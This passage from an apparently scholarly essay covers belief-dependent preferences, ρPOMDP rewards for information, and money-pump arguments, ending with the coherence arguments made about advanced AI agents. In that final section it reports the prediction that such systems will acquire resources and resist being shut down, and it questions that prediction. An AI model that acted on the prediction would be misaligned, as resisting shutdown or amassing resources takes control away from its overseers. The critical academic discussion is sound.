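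The condition in the first row is weak. Suppose the applicant would rather learn the decision today than wait. Then she must also prefer a coin toss between learning it today and getting her friend's hint to a coin toss between waiting and getting the hint. But her preference at a 50 per cent chance implies nothing about her preference at 10 per cent. In the last row, independence holds for every mixture of two-stage lotteries, and only the agent's attitude to the second stage is non-standard. The applicant who daydreams belongs in this row, and so do Kreps and Porteus's agents.

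These results assume that the probabilities are known and that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. They also assume that the agent can do nothing useful with the news, so any interest in it must be intrinsic.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

In games, a player's utility may depend on other players' beliefs. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*, replaced the usual utility u(z), where z is how the game ends, with u(z, h). Here h is an infinite hierarchy of beliefs: what the players believe about each other's strategies, what they believe about those beliefs, and so on. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, note that these infinite hierarchies make the theory hard to apply, and that the theory gives little guidance on how to model a particular emotion.

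Guilt is one of the easier ones. Suppose Ann has 10 units of money, gives Bob x of them, and feels guilty if he expected more. If e is what he expected, her utility might be

10 − x − 1.5 × max(0, e − x).

If she knows e, she gives Bob what he expected, because each unit she holds back gains her 1 but adds 1.5 in guilt. If she thinks he expected either 2 or 6, she gives 6 only when the probability of 6 is above two thirds. A table that includes Bob's expectation in the state represents her preferences, as with the guilty player earlier.

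The redescription has stranger effects when Bob can predict what Ann will do. Suppose she will bring him either flowers or chocolates and cares only about surprising him. If he expects flowers with probability q, flowers are worth 1 − q to her and chocolates are worth q. For any fixed q, this is an ordinary decision. But in equilibrium Bob's expectation has to match Ann's plan, so she can't plan on either gift with certainty. If he were sure she would bring flowers, she would prefer to bring chocolates, and vice versa. The only equilibrium is for her to choose each gift with probability 1/2. By contrast, an ordinary game in which only one player acts always has an equilibrium in which that player makes a definite choice.

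The 1989 framework covers only the beliefs players hold at the start. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended it to beliefs that change during play. Modeling reciprocity requires this extension, for example, when Ann decides Bob is unkind only after seeing his stingy offer and then wants to punish him.

Perea treats a psychological game as a collection of one-person decision problems, an approach close to the framework of conditional preference relations. However, each player's ranking may vary with the whole belief hierarchy. In ordinary finite games, it is always possible for everyone to be rational, believe that everyone is rational, believe that everyone believes it, and so on. Stephan Jagau and Perea show that this is impossible in some psychological games, because utility can depend on the infinite hierarchy in a way that no finite part of it determines.

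### Rewarding an agent for knowing things

Computer scientists use a similar idea for agents whose task is to find things out. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent that can't observe the state of the world directly. At each step the agent acts, makes an observation and updates its belief b by Bayes' rule. It also receives a reward r(s, a), which depends on the true state s and the action a. Its expected reward at b is

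ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a),

which is linear in b. In 2010 Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, proposed letting ρ be any function of the belief, and called the result a ρPOMDP. One of their examples rewards certainty. With two states, the reward is 0 when the agent thinks them equally likely, about 0.53 when it gives one of them 90 per cent, and 1 when it is certain.

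They give the example of an agent that has to find out where an object is hidden. After searching every place but one, the agent knows where the object is without having seen it, and no reward that depends only on the current state and action can reflect that. One could add the agent's entire history to the state, which would be a very literal way of making beliefs part of the outcome, but the number of states would explode. Araya-López and colleagues instead work with beliefs directly. The value of a belief satisfies

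V(b) = maxₐ [ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′)],

where b′ is the belief after observation o, and γ is a discount factor. Although ρ may be curved, the sum weights each future belief by its probability, just as the applicant's value was the average of her values at 80 and 20 per cent.

Araya-López and colleagues argue that designers sometimes have good reason to separate gathering information from using it, as when a robot explores an area and nobody knows in advance what it will discover. They are answering the objection that information is only a means, so a well-specified problem needs no reward for it. An agent rewarded for information in this way values its belief for its own sake, although its designer does not.

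They also proved that if ρ is convex (curved upwards, as rewards for certainty usually are), then so is the value function, and existing algorithms need only small changes. Rewards for preserving uncertainty, for example to protect privacy, usually curve the other way, so this result doesn't cover them. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) covers both kinds with a limit on how fast the value can change as the belief changes. For agents that plan indefinitely, earlier such limits held only for discount factors below 0.5, while Molloy's holds for any discount factor below 1.

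Designers usually set by hand how much a unit of information is worth compared with other rewards. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, argue that active inference, a theory from neuroscience, fixes this weight at exactly 1 if information is measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. In their experiments, agents with a weight of 1 generally did at least as well as agents that planned for reward alone. But the best weight was 0.5 in three of the five environments for which they list one, and in one of those three the agent with a weight of 1 spent too much effort gathering information.

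A theory probably also could not fix such a weight, because the unit of reward is arbitrary. In the same environment, Cooper and Velasquez calculate that an agent that can look only once will do so if the weight is above 0.6. By their formula, doubling every reward and cost raises this threshold to 1.2, so an agent with a weight of 1 would no longer look. The doubling would not change how an ordinary expected-utility agent behaves.

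### When every belief makes a new outcome

All these theories restrict how beliefs can enter the utility function. Without restrictions, the redescription explains everything and predicts almost nothing. Scholz and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *Partition Dependent Expected Utility*, show this by dividing the set of lotteries into cells and giving each cell its own utility function. The value of a lottery p is then

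Σ_z p(z) u(z, [p]),

where z runs over the prizes and [p] is the cell that contains p. If there is only one cell, this is ordinary expected utility. At the other extreme, every lottery has a cell to itself. Then we can take any numerical ranking V of the lotteries and set u(z, [p]) = V(p) for every prize. The expected utility of p is an average of copies of V(p), which is V(p) again. The agent's preferences only have to be complete, transitive and representable by some numbers.

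The unrestricted belief term had the same weakness. Even the walker who takes her umbrella at a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaves it at 40 and takes it again at 50 counts as maximising expected utility if we give "walk with umbrella, having believed 40 per cent" a low enough utility.

Independence constrains preferences only when a cell contains several lotteries. In Dillenberger and Raymond's theory, for example, a cell contains all the two-stage lotteries with the same overall probabilities. The cells also need a common scale, which Scholz and Troccoli Moretti ensure with an axiom they call Parallel Classes. Suppose p and p′ are in one cell and q and q′ are in another. If the agent is indifferent between p and q, and between p′ and q′, then she must be indifferent between any mixture of p and p′ and the same mixture of q and q′.

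For conditional preference relations, restricting the belief term can also make an explanation testable. Suppose a patient says that she cares about her beliefs only because certainty is a relief. Then a single table of utilities must fit her preferences at all the beliefs where she is not certain, and all three axioms for a pair must hold across those beliefs. If she violates one of them, her explanation is wrong or incomplete. If she instead says that she dislikes suspense, every belief may need its own utilities, but a researcher can still assume a formula for the feeling, such as k·p(1 − p). This adds only one unknown number, k, and a handful of choices could show that the formula is wrong.

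### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome proposed a more general limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He argued that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. These preferences seem to form a cycle. If it is rational for Maurice to care about cowardice, then staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and there is no cycle. Otherwise, the two are the same outcome and his preferences are irrational.

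By this standard, the walker with the odd umbrella habit is still irrational, because a dry walk is equally good whether the forecast was 40 or 50 per cent. The patient who dreads a disease is easier to defend, because dread is unpleasant and it is rational to prefer a month without it.

Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume object that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent, and doesn't dictate what people care about. On their view, if the walker minds having believed 40 per cent, then having believed it makes the outcome different for her. Broome answers in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993) that the consistency requirement then rules out no preferences, because any set of preferences is consistent if the outcomes are described finely enough. A Humean can reply that the walker's own preferences determine whether the outcomes differ, since we could ask her whether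 she would mind swapping one of these dry walks for the other. But she never faces that choice, so we would have to rely on what she says.

Broome seems right that the axioms need a further principle, but his helps less with beliefs than with umbrellas. If it is rational to mind dread, and dread grows a little with each percentage point of risk, then a month spent believing the risk is 40 per cent and a month spent believing it is 41 per cent are legitimately different outcomes. Every belief again makes a new outcome, and the axioms constrain preferences no more than before. A redescription can therefore be legitimate without being testable. To make it testable, we need assumptions about how strong the feeling is and how it varies with the believed risk.

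### What choices can reveal

Even with such assumptions, choices about information can leave important questions open. The applicant who daydreams has value 2p + p² at p. A second applicant, who doesn't care about the job and simply hates suspense, has value −p(1 − p). Both start with a 50 per cent chance of getting the job.

| | no news | the friend's hint | the decision today |
|---|---|---|---|
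| daydreamer | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.5 |
| hates suspense | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0 |

Every entry in the second row is exactly 1.5 lower, so the two applicants will pay the same for any piece of news. Their values differ by 3p, and under Bayes' rule the average belief after any news equals the belief before it, so the average difference is always 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. More generally, when people update correctly, their choices of information do not uniquely determine how they feel about different beliefs, a result Salonia credits to Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) and Liang (2017).

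Salonia gets round this by studying people who don't update correctly. In his theory, an agent first chooses a contingent menu, which determines what options she will have in each state. When a menu appears, she learns something about the state from the fact that it is this menu and not another. Then she picks an option from it. By that time she is tempted to read the evidence as whatever she would most like it to be, within what it leaves possible. If E is expected utility under the correct belief and E* is expected utility under the distorted one, the value of a menu is

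max [E(f) + αE*(f)] − α max E*(f),

where both maxima are over the options f in the menu, and α measures the strength of the temptation.

Suppose an investor checks her account and learns that the market isn't bad. It is equally likely to be good or normal, but she would love to think that it is good. She can buy a fund that gains 4 if the market is good and loses 6 if it is normal, or leave her money alone. The fund is correctly valued at −1, but her distorted view values it at 4. If α is 0.1, she leaves her money alone, but resisting the temptation to buy leaves her worse off by 0.4. If α is 0.5, she buys the fund and is worse off by 1. (The pleasure of the good news is the same whatever she does, so it doesn't affect these comparisons.) She would therefore give up as much as 0.4 in the first case, and 1 in the second, to commit herself in advance to leaving the money alone, and an experimenter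 can observe this demand for commitment.

Salonia's result relies mainly on two axioms. One restricts independence to contingent menus that lead to the same inferences about the state. The other rules out temptation whenever the same option is best under both the true evidence and the evidence the agent would prefer, which ties her distortions to her tastes. Given these and six more standard axioms, he proves that choices among contingent menus determine the agent's initial belief, the way she distorts evidence and her utility function, apart from its unit and zero point. They also determine α whenever there is any temptation. The distorted beliefs do not average out to the initial one, so a term like 3p can now be detected from her choices.

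The method works only when the agent distorts her beliefs, so it couldn't tell the two applicants apart if both updated correctly. It also requires the agent to foresee the distortion. An investor who fools herself without expecting to has no reason to pay for commitment, so an observer would wrongly conclude that she interprets the evidence correctly.

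## Whether violating the axioms leads to a sure loss

Once beliefs are part of the outcome, the patient with two clinics maximises expected utility again. A critic can still ask whether her original preferences could harm her. A *coherence argument* is meant to show that an agent who violates some axiom can be led to a worse outcome than it could have had. The best-known kind uses a money pump.

A trader could cause the patient a sure loss. The patient holds a contract with the ordinary clinic and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she carries the gene variant. At that belief, the discreet clinic is better by 0.5, so she pays 0.2 to switch. Once she gets her test result, whatever it is, she finds the ordinary clinic better by 0.5, so she pays another 0.2 to switch back. She ends up with her original contract and 0.4 less than she started with.

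The same trades seem to work against any agent that strictly prefers b at two beliefs p and q but strictly prefers a at some mixture r = (1 − λ)p + λq. The trader needs news that moves the agent's belief from r to either p or q. In principle such news always exists, because someone who knows the true state s could send one of two letters, choosing the second with probability λq(s)/r(s). By Bayes' rule, the first letter moves the agent's belief to p and the second to q.

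### What the trades take for granted

The patient has to update by Bayes' rule, so that her present belief is the average of the beliefs she might hold later. If she is in denial and a bad result moves her only from 50 to 60 per cent, she still prefers the discreet clinic and the trader gets no second payment. The test also has to be accurate enough. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time takes her to 80 or 20 per cent, where the discreet clinic is still better by 0.14. With a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, she would pay to switch back, but no more than 0.14.

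The options must also stay the same while she learns. Recall the patient who has to book either a treatment or a holiday in advance if she uses the ordinary clinic, but can book late at the discreet one. At 50 per cent, the ordinary clinic is worth 0.5 to her and the discreet one 0.75. Suppose she pays 0.1 to switch to the discreet clinic, gets her result, and pays 0.1 to switch back. She is now certain to make the right booking, so she ends with 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 instead of 0.5. The trades gave her an option she did not have at the start, which was to use the ordinary clinic and book after getting her result.

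Another assumption is that she doesn't foresee the second trade. If she knows that her result is due in an hour, she can work out that the two payments would buy her only an hour at the discreet clinic, and so keep her money. If the trader knows this and she doesn't, her loss may show only that she was badly informed. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance. She also avoids the loss if she decides at the start to stay with the ordinary clinic and sticks to that decision.

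Finally, the trades take for granted that the time she spent in doubt was worth nothing in itself. Suppose the contracts run from week to week, the earlier numbers are values per week, and the result arrives after the first week. Her options are:

| | first week | second week | fees | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse both trades | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| accept only the first | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
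| accept both | −0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

She does best by accepting both trades, and would accept them even with perfect foresight. She paid 0.4 for a week without posters and questionnaires, which is worth 0.5 to her even after subtracting the discreet clinic's higher price. The trades count as a money pump only if we consider her contracts and money and ignore the value of that week.

This last assumption is false under intrinsic belief dependence, but she can still overpay. If each trade cost 0.3, accepting both would leave her at −1.1, and a patient who looked no further than the next trade would still accept. The same would happen at 0.2 per trade if the doubt lasted less than 0.8 of a week. But these losses come from failing to look ahead, and a patient with foresight would refuse.

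*Money-Pump Arguments* supports this reading, perhaps unintentionally. In the book, a final outcome includes everything the agent cares about, and the rule for telling outcomes apart is much like Broome's. It is rational to prefer a week without unpleasant reminders to a week with them, so the patient who ends up back at the ordinary clinic has not returned to the outcome she would have had without trading. Since her preferences over these fuller outcomes maximise expected utility, foresight is enough to protect her from a sure loss. She can always plan to refuse every offer, and she never chooses a plan that she values less than that one.

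That holds as long as her feelings depend only on her belief about the state. Suppose instead that she can have an operation next week that is worth 1 to her, but expecting it will cause her dread worth −1.5. On the day, the dread will be over and she will go ahead. She knows this now, so she expects a total of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and she would pay 0.3 today to make the operation impossible. If she could have counted on herself to refuse, she would have had the same calm week and no operation for free. This is a sure loss, and it arises because she cares about her beliefs. But the belief involved is about her own future choice, so the loss has nothing to do with the axioms for a pair.

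### A pump that survives foresight

The walker who prepares for the most likely weather can't defend herself as the patient did. Suppose she has her umbrella with her and thinks the chance of dry weather is 30 per cent, rain 40 and snow 30. Rain is the most likely, so she wants the umbrella. A forecast will soon raise the chance of either dry weather or snow to 50 per cent and lower the other to 10, leaving rain at 40. Either way, rain will no longer be the most likely, so she will leave the umbrella behind.

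She can predict that if she waits for the forecast, she will go without an umbrella whatever the weather. At her present belief she would rather have one, so if a trader offers to chain the umbrella to her wrist for a small fee, she accepts. In all three kinds of weather, she then has the umbrella she already had and less money. In this case the time before the forecast is worth nothing to her, because she cares about her belief only as a guide to the weather.

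This is a version of what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Independence Money Pump. Because she pays at the first step, the argument avoids a common objection to backward induction, the method of reasoning about later trades. The objection is that backward induction usually assumes the agent would trust her own rationality even after choosing irrationally. In a pump that ends with the first prescribed choice, she only has to trust herself at points she could reach without a mistake.

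A related argument needs no trader at all. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, considers someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B, but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. Chance decides whether she gets C or a choice between A and B. Before chance decides, the plan to pick B looks better. If she does get the choice, A looks better. Whichever plan she follows, there is a point at which she acts against her own preference. Gustafsson's argument rests on two principles:

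- Prospect Guidance: a rational agent never follows a plan when another available plan has a prospect she prefers.
- Preferential Invulnerability: rational preferences never force anyone, in any possible situation, to break a requirement of rationality.

The argument also applies to the walker, since keeping the umbrella goes against her preference after the forecast and leaving it goes against her preference now. It also assumes Bayesian updating and that "no umbrella, whatever the forecast" is the same prospect as "no umbrella" today. The patient rejects that second assumption, because she prefers being at the ordinary clinic after a result to being there in doubt.

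Someone may object to Preferential Invulnerability that preferences can be reasonable for the situations people actually meet even if they cause trouble in a contrived one. This seems a fair point against the argument's practical importance, but it is weaker as a defence of the walker's rule, because forecasts that shift the odds between dry weather and snow are not especially contrived.

### Paying for the same lottery

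Gustafsson's two principles don't rule out the typical preferences in Allais's example, because the subject may be indifferent between the two options once she knows that the ball is black or red. He therefore adds two premises. The first is that if she strictly prefers one option, she must still prefer it when every prize in it is very slightly worse. The second is that if every prize in one lottery is worse than an equally probable prize in another, she must prefer the other lottery.

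We can see how the argument works by letting a coin decide which of Allais's two choices the subject faces. On heads she holds the risky option with a large chance of a million, and can pay a dollar to swap it for a million for certain. On tails she holds an 11 per cent chance of a million, and can pay a dollar for a 10 per cent chance of five million. The typical subject pays both times. Before the toss, her overall probabilities are:

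| prize | if she never swaps | if she always swaps |
|---|---|---|
| five million | 5% | 5% |
| one million | 50% | 50% |
| nothing | 45% | 45% |

She pays a dollar for the lottery she already had. Foresight doesn't help, because she makes only one choice after the coin lands and has no later trade to anticipate.

The subject can defend her trades if she values certainty for its own sake. Swapping gives her a 50 per cent chance of knowing for a while that the million is hers, whereas if she never swaps, she can't be sure of it until the ball is drawn. That chance may be a bargain at a dollar if the ball is drawn a month later, but it is harder to say what she has bought if the ball is drawn immediately. So the same trades can be exploitation or a fair purchase depending on how long the uncertainty lasts, which the usual statement of the example leaves out.

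### Sticking to a plan

The walker could avoid the fee by deciding to keep her umbrella whatever the forecast turned out to be. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions and rejects all of them as replies to money pumps. Its objections depend on what keeping to the plan involves.

If she keeps the umbrella although she would now rather leave it, she is acting against a preference that already takes into account everything she cares about. If adopting the plan changes her preference, she escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences that the argument was directed against. If adopting the plan makes her unable to deviate, she has an option that the original set-up didn't include (the chain, in the walker's case), and the trader can charge her for it.

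She could instead say that she cares about keeping to her plans, so that "umbrella, as planned" is better than "umbrella". The book answers that whatever reasons she had for the plan no longer apply once the forecast has arrived, and that merely having adopted the plan gives her no reason to follow it. It treats a desire not to be money-pumped the same way, since the loss may be a sunk cost by the time she could act on that desire.

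These answers are fairly persuasive against the walker, whose rule gives her no reason to carry an umbrella when dry weather is most likely. But they rely on a view about what it is rational to care about, which the book admits is a departure from purely formal decision theory. They also rely on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that an option's rationality depends only on what the agent can still reach. The person who slams the door only if Barbara would have shouted violates this principle, since Barbara's shouting is no longer possible. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea handles such a person by including in the outcome what Barbara would have done. Defenders of the principle can accept this approach if they think it is rational to care about Barbara's intentions. So the principle can't determine what belongs in the outcome, because we have to decide that before we can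 apply it.

Some economists accept that unreachable outcomes matter and let them affect how preferences change with new information. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, argues that the decisions the agent would have made in those unreachable situations matter too. His updating method keeps the agent's later choices in line with her plan without requiring expected utility. A walker who updated this way would avoid a sure loss to the trader, but her ranking after the forecast would depend on more than her new belief, which a conditional preference relation does not allow.

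### Turning down free information

Even before she met the trader, the walker had a reason to avoid the free forecast. If she sees it, she will leave her umbrella behind, and she would now rather take it. *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker 1988) showed that this problem arises for anyone who violates independence.

In his argument, a decision maker prefers lottery B to lottery A, but prefers a mixture of A and a third lottery, C, to a mixture of B and C with the same probabilities. Before she chooses between the mixtures, she can find out for free whether she has drawn C. If she learns that she hasn't, she will choose B, so finding out amounts to choosing the mixture with B. She prefers the mixture with A, which she can still choose if she doesn't find out, so she declines the free information.

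Someone who compares all lotteries, ranks them transitively and never declines free information must satisfy independence. This is the converse of the point that more information is always desirable under expected utility. He assumes only that the decision maker can predict her later choice, not that she would approve of it in advance. He regards approval in advance as more or less equivalent to independence, so if he had assumed it, his argument would have lost its force.

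However, as shown earlier, someone can violate both preservation axioms yet never refuse a free test. This is also true of the patient who dislikes the reminders, because the value of her better option without information, max(−4p(1 − p), −0.5), is convex in p. At 50 per cent, a perfect test improves her position from −0.5 to 0.

She is not a counterexample to Wakker, because his argument requires that the information change only her probabilities. He mentions people who fear bad news or want to avoid responsibility, and says that such motives should be included in the model at the appropriate place. That is sensible, but it makes his conclusion easier to defend than to apply. Wakker notes that a reader may find the defence circular, since any apparent violation of independence can be attributed to the information having changed something else. He suggests that readers may take the paper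 as a proposal about how to set up decision problems rather than as a real argument for independence.

The patient's preferences between clinics don't even determine whether she wants information. Another patient might enjoy suspense, but only at the discreet clinic, where it is worth 4p(1 − p) to her. The ordinary clinic is worth 0.5 to her at every belief. The difference between the clinics is again 4p(1 − p) − 0.5, so she ranks them as the first patient does. But when p is 50 per cent, the discreet clinic is worth 1 to her, and after a perfect test the better clinic would be worth only 0.5. She would therefore pay a trader up to 0.5 to avoid the test, and in return she would keep the suspense she enjoys.

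### When the violation involves indifference

The easiest violations to exploit are those with strict preferences on both sides. A walker who is indifferent between taking and leaving the umbrella when certain of dry weather or of rain, but prefers to take it at probabilities in between, violates only preservation of indifference. At a 50 per cent chance of rain, she pays the trader 20 pence to take it. Once she knows the weather, she is indifferent and might hand it back for nothing, but the trader can ensure that she does by offering her 5 pence. She ends without the umbrella, as she began, and 15 pence poorer.

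This works only if a small payment breaks her indifference. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and is still indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. The book argues that such indifference is as open to exploitation as having no preference at all. And if the walker liked having the umbrella because it reassured her, she got some reassurance for her 15 pence, just as the patient got her quiet week.

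A band of indifference is harder to exploit. The walker who is indifferent from 20 to 30 per cent rain, and prefers to take the umbrella above that, violates preservation of strict preference at 25 per cent. A forecast could take her from there to 40 per cent, with probability one quarter, or to 20 per cent. No simple swap and swap back makes her pay in both cases, because at 20 per cent she is still indifferent. But the trader can set these prices:

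| forecast | take the umbrella | go without |
|---|---|---|
| 40% rain | 50 pence | free |
| 20% rain | free | 1 penny |

She will take the umbrella after either forecast, assuming that at 40 per cent it is worth 50 pence to her. Before the forecast, this means an umbrella with a one-quarter chance of a 50-pence charge. She is indifferent between a free umbrella and no umbrella, so she prefers no umbrella to one that might carry a charge. She therefore pays 2 pence now to be certain of going without, although she could have gone without after the forecast for at most a penny.

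The trader needs more premises here than against the walker who prepares for the most likely weather. The agent's preferences must be complete and transitive, small payments must break ties, and adding a possible charge to an option must make it worse. Gustafsson finds the same pattern for lotteries. His two principles are enough when both preferences are strict and opposed, but when one is an indifference, he also needs completeness, transitivity and two premises about slightly worse prizes.

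He also shows that weakening the independence axiom doesn't avoid this. His example is a deliberately implausible theory he calls Cancelling Utility Theory, in which each prospect's value is the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a "cancelling" outcome, or zero if the difference is negative. An agent who follows it prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but is indifferent between them when each is mixed equally with a cancelling outcome. She satisfies the other three standard axioms and never has the two opposed strict preferences that the simple argument needs, but she does not maximise expected utility.

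### Jumps, gaps and cycles

No comparable pump works against an agent who violates only continuity. To run the simple pump, the trader needs the agent to strictly prefer a to b now but find b at least as good as a after every possible piece of news. An agent who satisfies both preservation axioms can't have these preferences, even if she violates continuity, because the axioms would require her to find b at least as good now.

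The walker who leaves her umbrella at home unless rain is certain would pay, say, 20 pence to be rid of it even when the chance of rain is 99.9999 per cent. She will almost certainly regret this. But there is a one-in-a-million chance that the day stays dry and she gets what she paid for, so she never faces a sure loss.

*Money-Pump Arguments* reaches a similar conclusion about the continuity axiom for lotteries. It describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. She will pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk. The book calls this "almost" a money-pump argument, which requires a separate principle against paying a fixed sum for a change that almost certainly makes no difference. The book questions whether this principle is as plausible as the one against ordinary exploitation. The principle seems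 too strong for the patient who pays for an experimental treatment because any chance at all gives her hope, since she is certain to have that hope even though the treatment will almost certainly not work.

Sure-loss arguments traditionally target violations of transitivity. The book opens with a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean charges him $20 for each trade around this cycle, and he ends up with his original contract and $60 less. With foresight, the professor would stop after one trade. But the dean can instead ask for $20 at the start to leave him alone, and warn him that he will otherwise offer the associate post and then, if the professor declines, the assistant post. The professor can predict that he would take the assistant post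 at the end, so he would take the associate post when it was offered. Since he prefers the full professorship minus $20 to the associate post, he pays to keep his own contract.

Gaps in preference are harder to exploit. Suppose a patient can't rank two clinics, even when the first adds a small fee. She may swap the first clinic without the fee for the second, and then swap the second for the first with the fee. Her preferences permit both swaps but don't require either. In his 2020 paper, Gustafsson suggested that sequential-dominance arguments can't establish completeness. In his later book, he gives a money-pump argument for completeness, with the extra premise that an agent should take precautions against choices she might make later. An agent who follows her plans unless she prefers not to would escape the pump, but Gustafsson replies that it isn't irrational for her to abandon a plan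 she doesn't prefer.

### Three or more choices

No table of utilities fits the walker who is indifferent between her coat and waterproofs at a 95 per cent chance of rain instead of 90, although her preferences satisfy transitivity and the axioms for every pair. The simple money pump can't cause her a sure loss, even if she never looks ahead and the news arrives in many stages.

To see this, suppose she starts with some choice x, pays to exchange it for y, makes any number of further exchanges as news arrives, and ends with x in every case. After the last piece of news, she trades for x or already has it, so x is at least as good as what she held just before. Since this is true after every possible piece of news, preservation implies that it was also true before the news. By transitivity, we can repeat this step back to the start, where x must be at least as good as y. But she paid to exchange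 x for y, so she strictly preferred y, which is a contradiction.

Gustafsson's arguments and Wakker's concern lotteries and don't address the linear-intensity axioms of Perea. The trades based on Allais's example do extend to them, however. Suppose a forecaster will draw one of 81 tickets, each of which carries a forecast. For each forecast, the trader gives the walker something to wear and offers her a swap:

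| tickets | chance of rain | she has | she can swap it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | umbrella | nothing |
| 15 | 40% | nothing | coat |
| 25 | 60% | coat | umbrella |
| 6 | 70% | waterproofs | nothing |
| 16 | 82.5% | umbrella | waterproofs |
| 10 | 90% | waterproofs | coat |

She is indifferent about the first five swaps but will pay for the last one, which she strictly prefers because her coat and waterproofs don't tie until the chance of rain reaches 95 per cent. But if she makes every swap, each combination of clothing and weather has the same overall probability as if she makes none. For example, she has an umbrella in the rain with probability 15/81 either way, since 9 × 0.2 + 16 × 0.825 = 25 × 0.6 = 15. The trader can make her strictly prefer all six swaps by slightly changing the forecasts and the numbers of tickets, and then she pays whichever ticket comes up.

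If she were indifferent between the coat and the waterproofs at 90 per cent, as her other switching points imply, she would be indifferent about the last swap too, and the trader would earn nothing. So the trader profits only because of the inconsistency that can't be seen at any single belief. But the trades amount to a loss only if she cares about nothing except the overall probabilities of the combinations. Her conditional preference relation doesn't compare combinations in this way, so this premise adds a good deal to what the framework assumes about her.

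### Consistent plans without expected utility

The simple pump fails against this walker, which suggests that an agent can be consistent over time without maximising expected utility. *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility* establishes a result of this kind for players who may move several times in a game. A strategy is *sequentially optimal* if it is best for the player at every point where she might have to move, given what she believes there. Perea identifies one set of conditions on conditional preference relations that guarantees dynamic consistency, and another that guarantees the existence of a sequentially optimal strategy. Expected utility implies these conditions, but they are basic and much weaker. A player can also be dynamically consistent and care only about consequences without maximising expected utility.

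This is compatible with Wakker's remark that dynamic consistency is more or less equivalent to independence, because Wakker's decision maker ranks every mixture of lotteries, whereas Perea's player makes far fewer comparisons and so has fewer ways to be inconsistent. In the umbrella examples, even if a walker never makes a choice that every possible piece of news would make her want to reverse, she may still jump from one choice to another without a point of indifference, or have preference intensities that don't fit together.

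Hill (2020) challenges the supposed conflict between dynamic consistency and non-expected utility more generally. He argues that the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly, because the theorist chooses the contingencies over which the agent is supposed to plan, and that the conflict disappears if we use the contingencies the agent actually envisages. A walker who never expected a forecast has no plan for what to do when it arrives, so she can't depart from one. This helps her less against the trader in the foresight-proof pump, who tells her about the forecast before asking for his fee. She then envisages the forecast and has to decide what she would do when it arrives.

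## Coherence arguments about advanced AI agents

Philosophers usually offer money pumps as evidence about how an agent ought to choose, but some AI researchers use them to predict how advanced AI systems will choose. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that such systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour, because a system whose choices don't fit expected utility has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources and get nothing in return. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats his example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis.

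Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a large family of theorems that all seem to show that if an agent avoids dominated strategies, we can view it as weighting utilities by probabilities and choosing the option with the highest total. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

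Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the argument as three premises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least roughly comparable to humans across most cognitive tasks:

- Exploitability: for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, someone could offer an agent that violates it a series of trades leading to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way, because developers will work hard to make it competent, and an exploitable system is less competent.
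- Informativeness: knowing that AGI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The first two premises, together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, imply that AGI will act like an expected-utility maximiser. The third premise makes that conclusion matter in practice. Proponents often then predict that such a system will acquire resources and resist being shut down.

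This conclusion is about what AI systems will do, whereas Gustafsson's is about what rationality requires. Neither conclusion implies the other. Many people make Allais's choices even if they shouldn't, and a system might satisfy every axiom because someone programmed it with a table of utilities. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong review of Omohundro's argument, points out that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser.

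The prediction therefore needs a mechanism, and Levine (2026) suggests two in *Math for AI Safety*. Competition may remove agents that keep losing resources, and reinforcement learning trains agents on a numerical reward, which is already an explicit objective. But both mechanisms respond to actual losses, while the exploitability premise is about losses a trader could cause.

### Whether a theorem supports the first premise

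EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem establishes the exploitability premise. (EJT is the philosopher Elliott Thornley.) He goes through the results that people usually cite:

| result | what it establishes | why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
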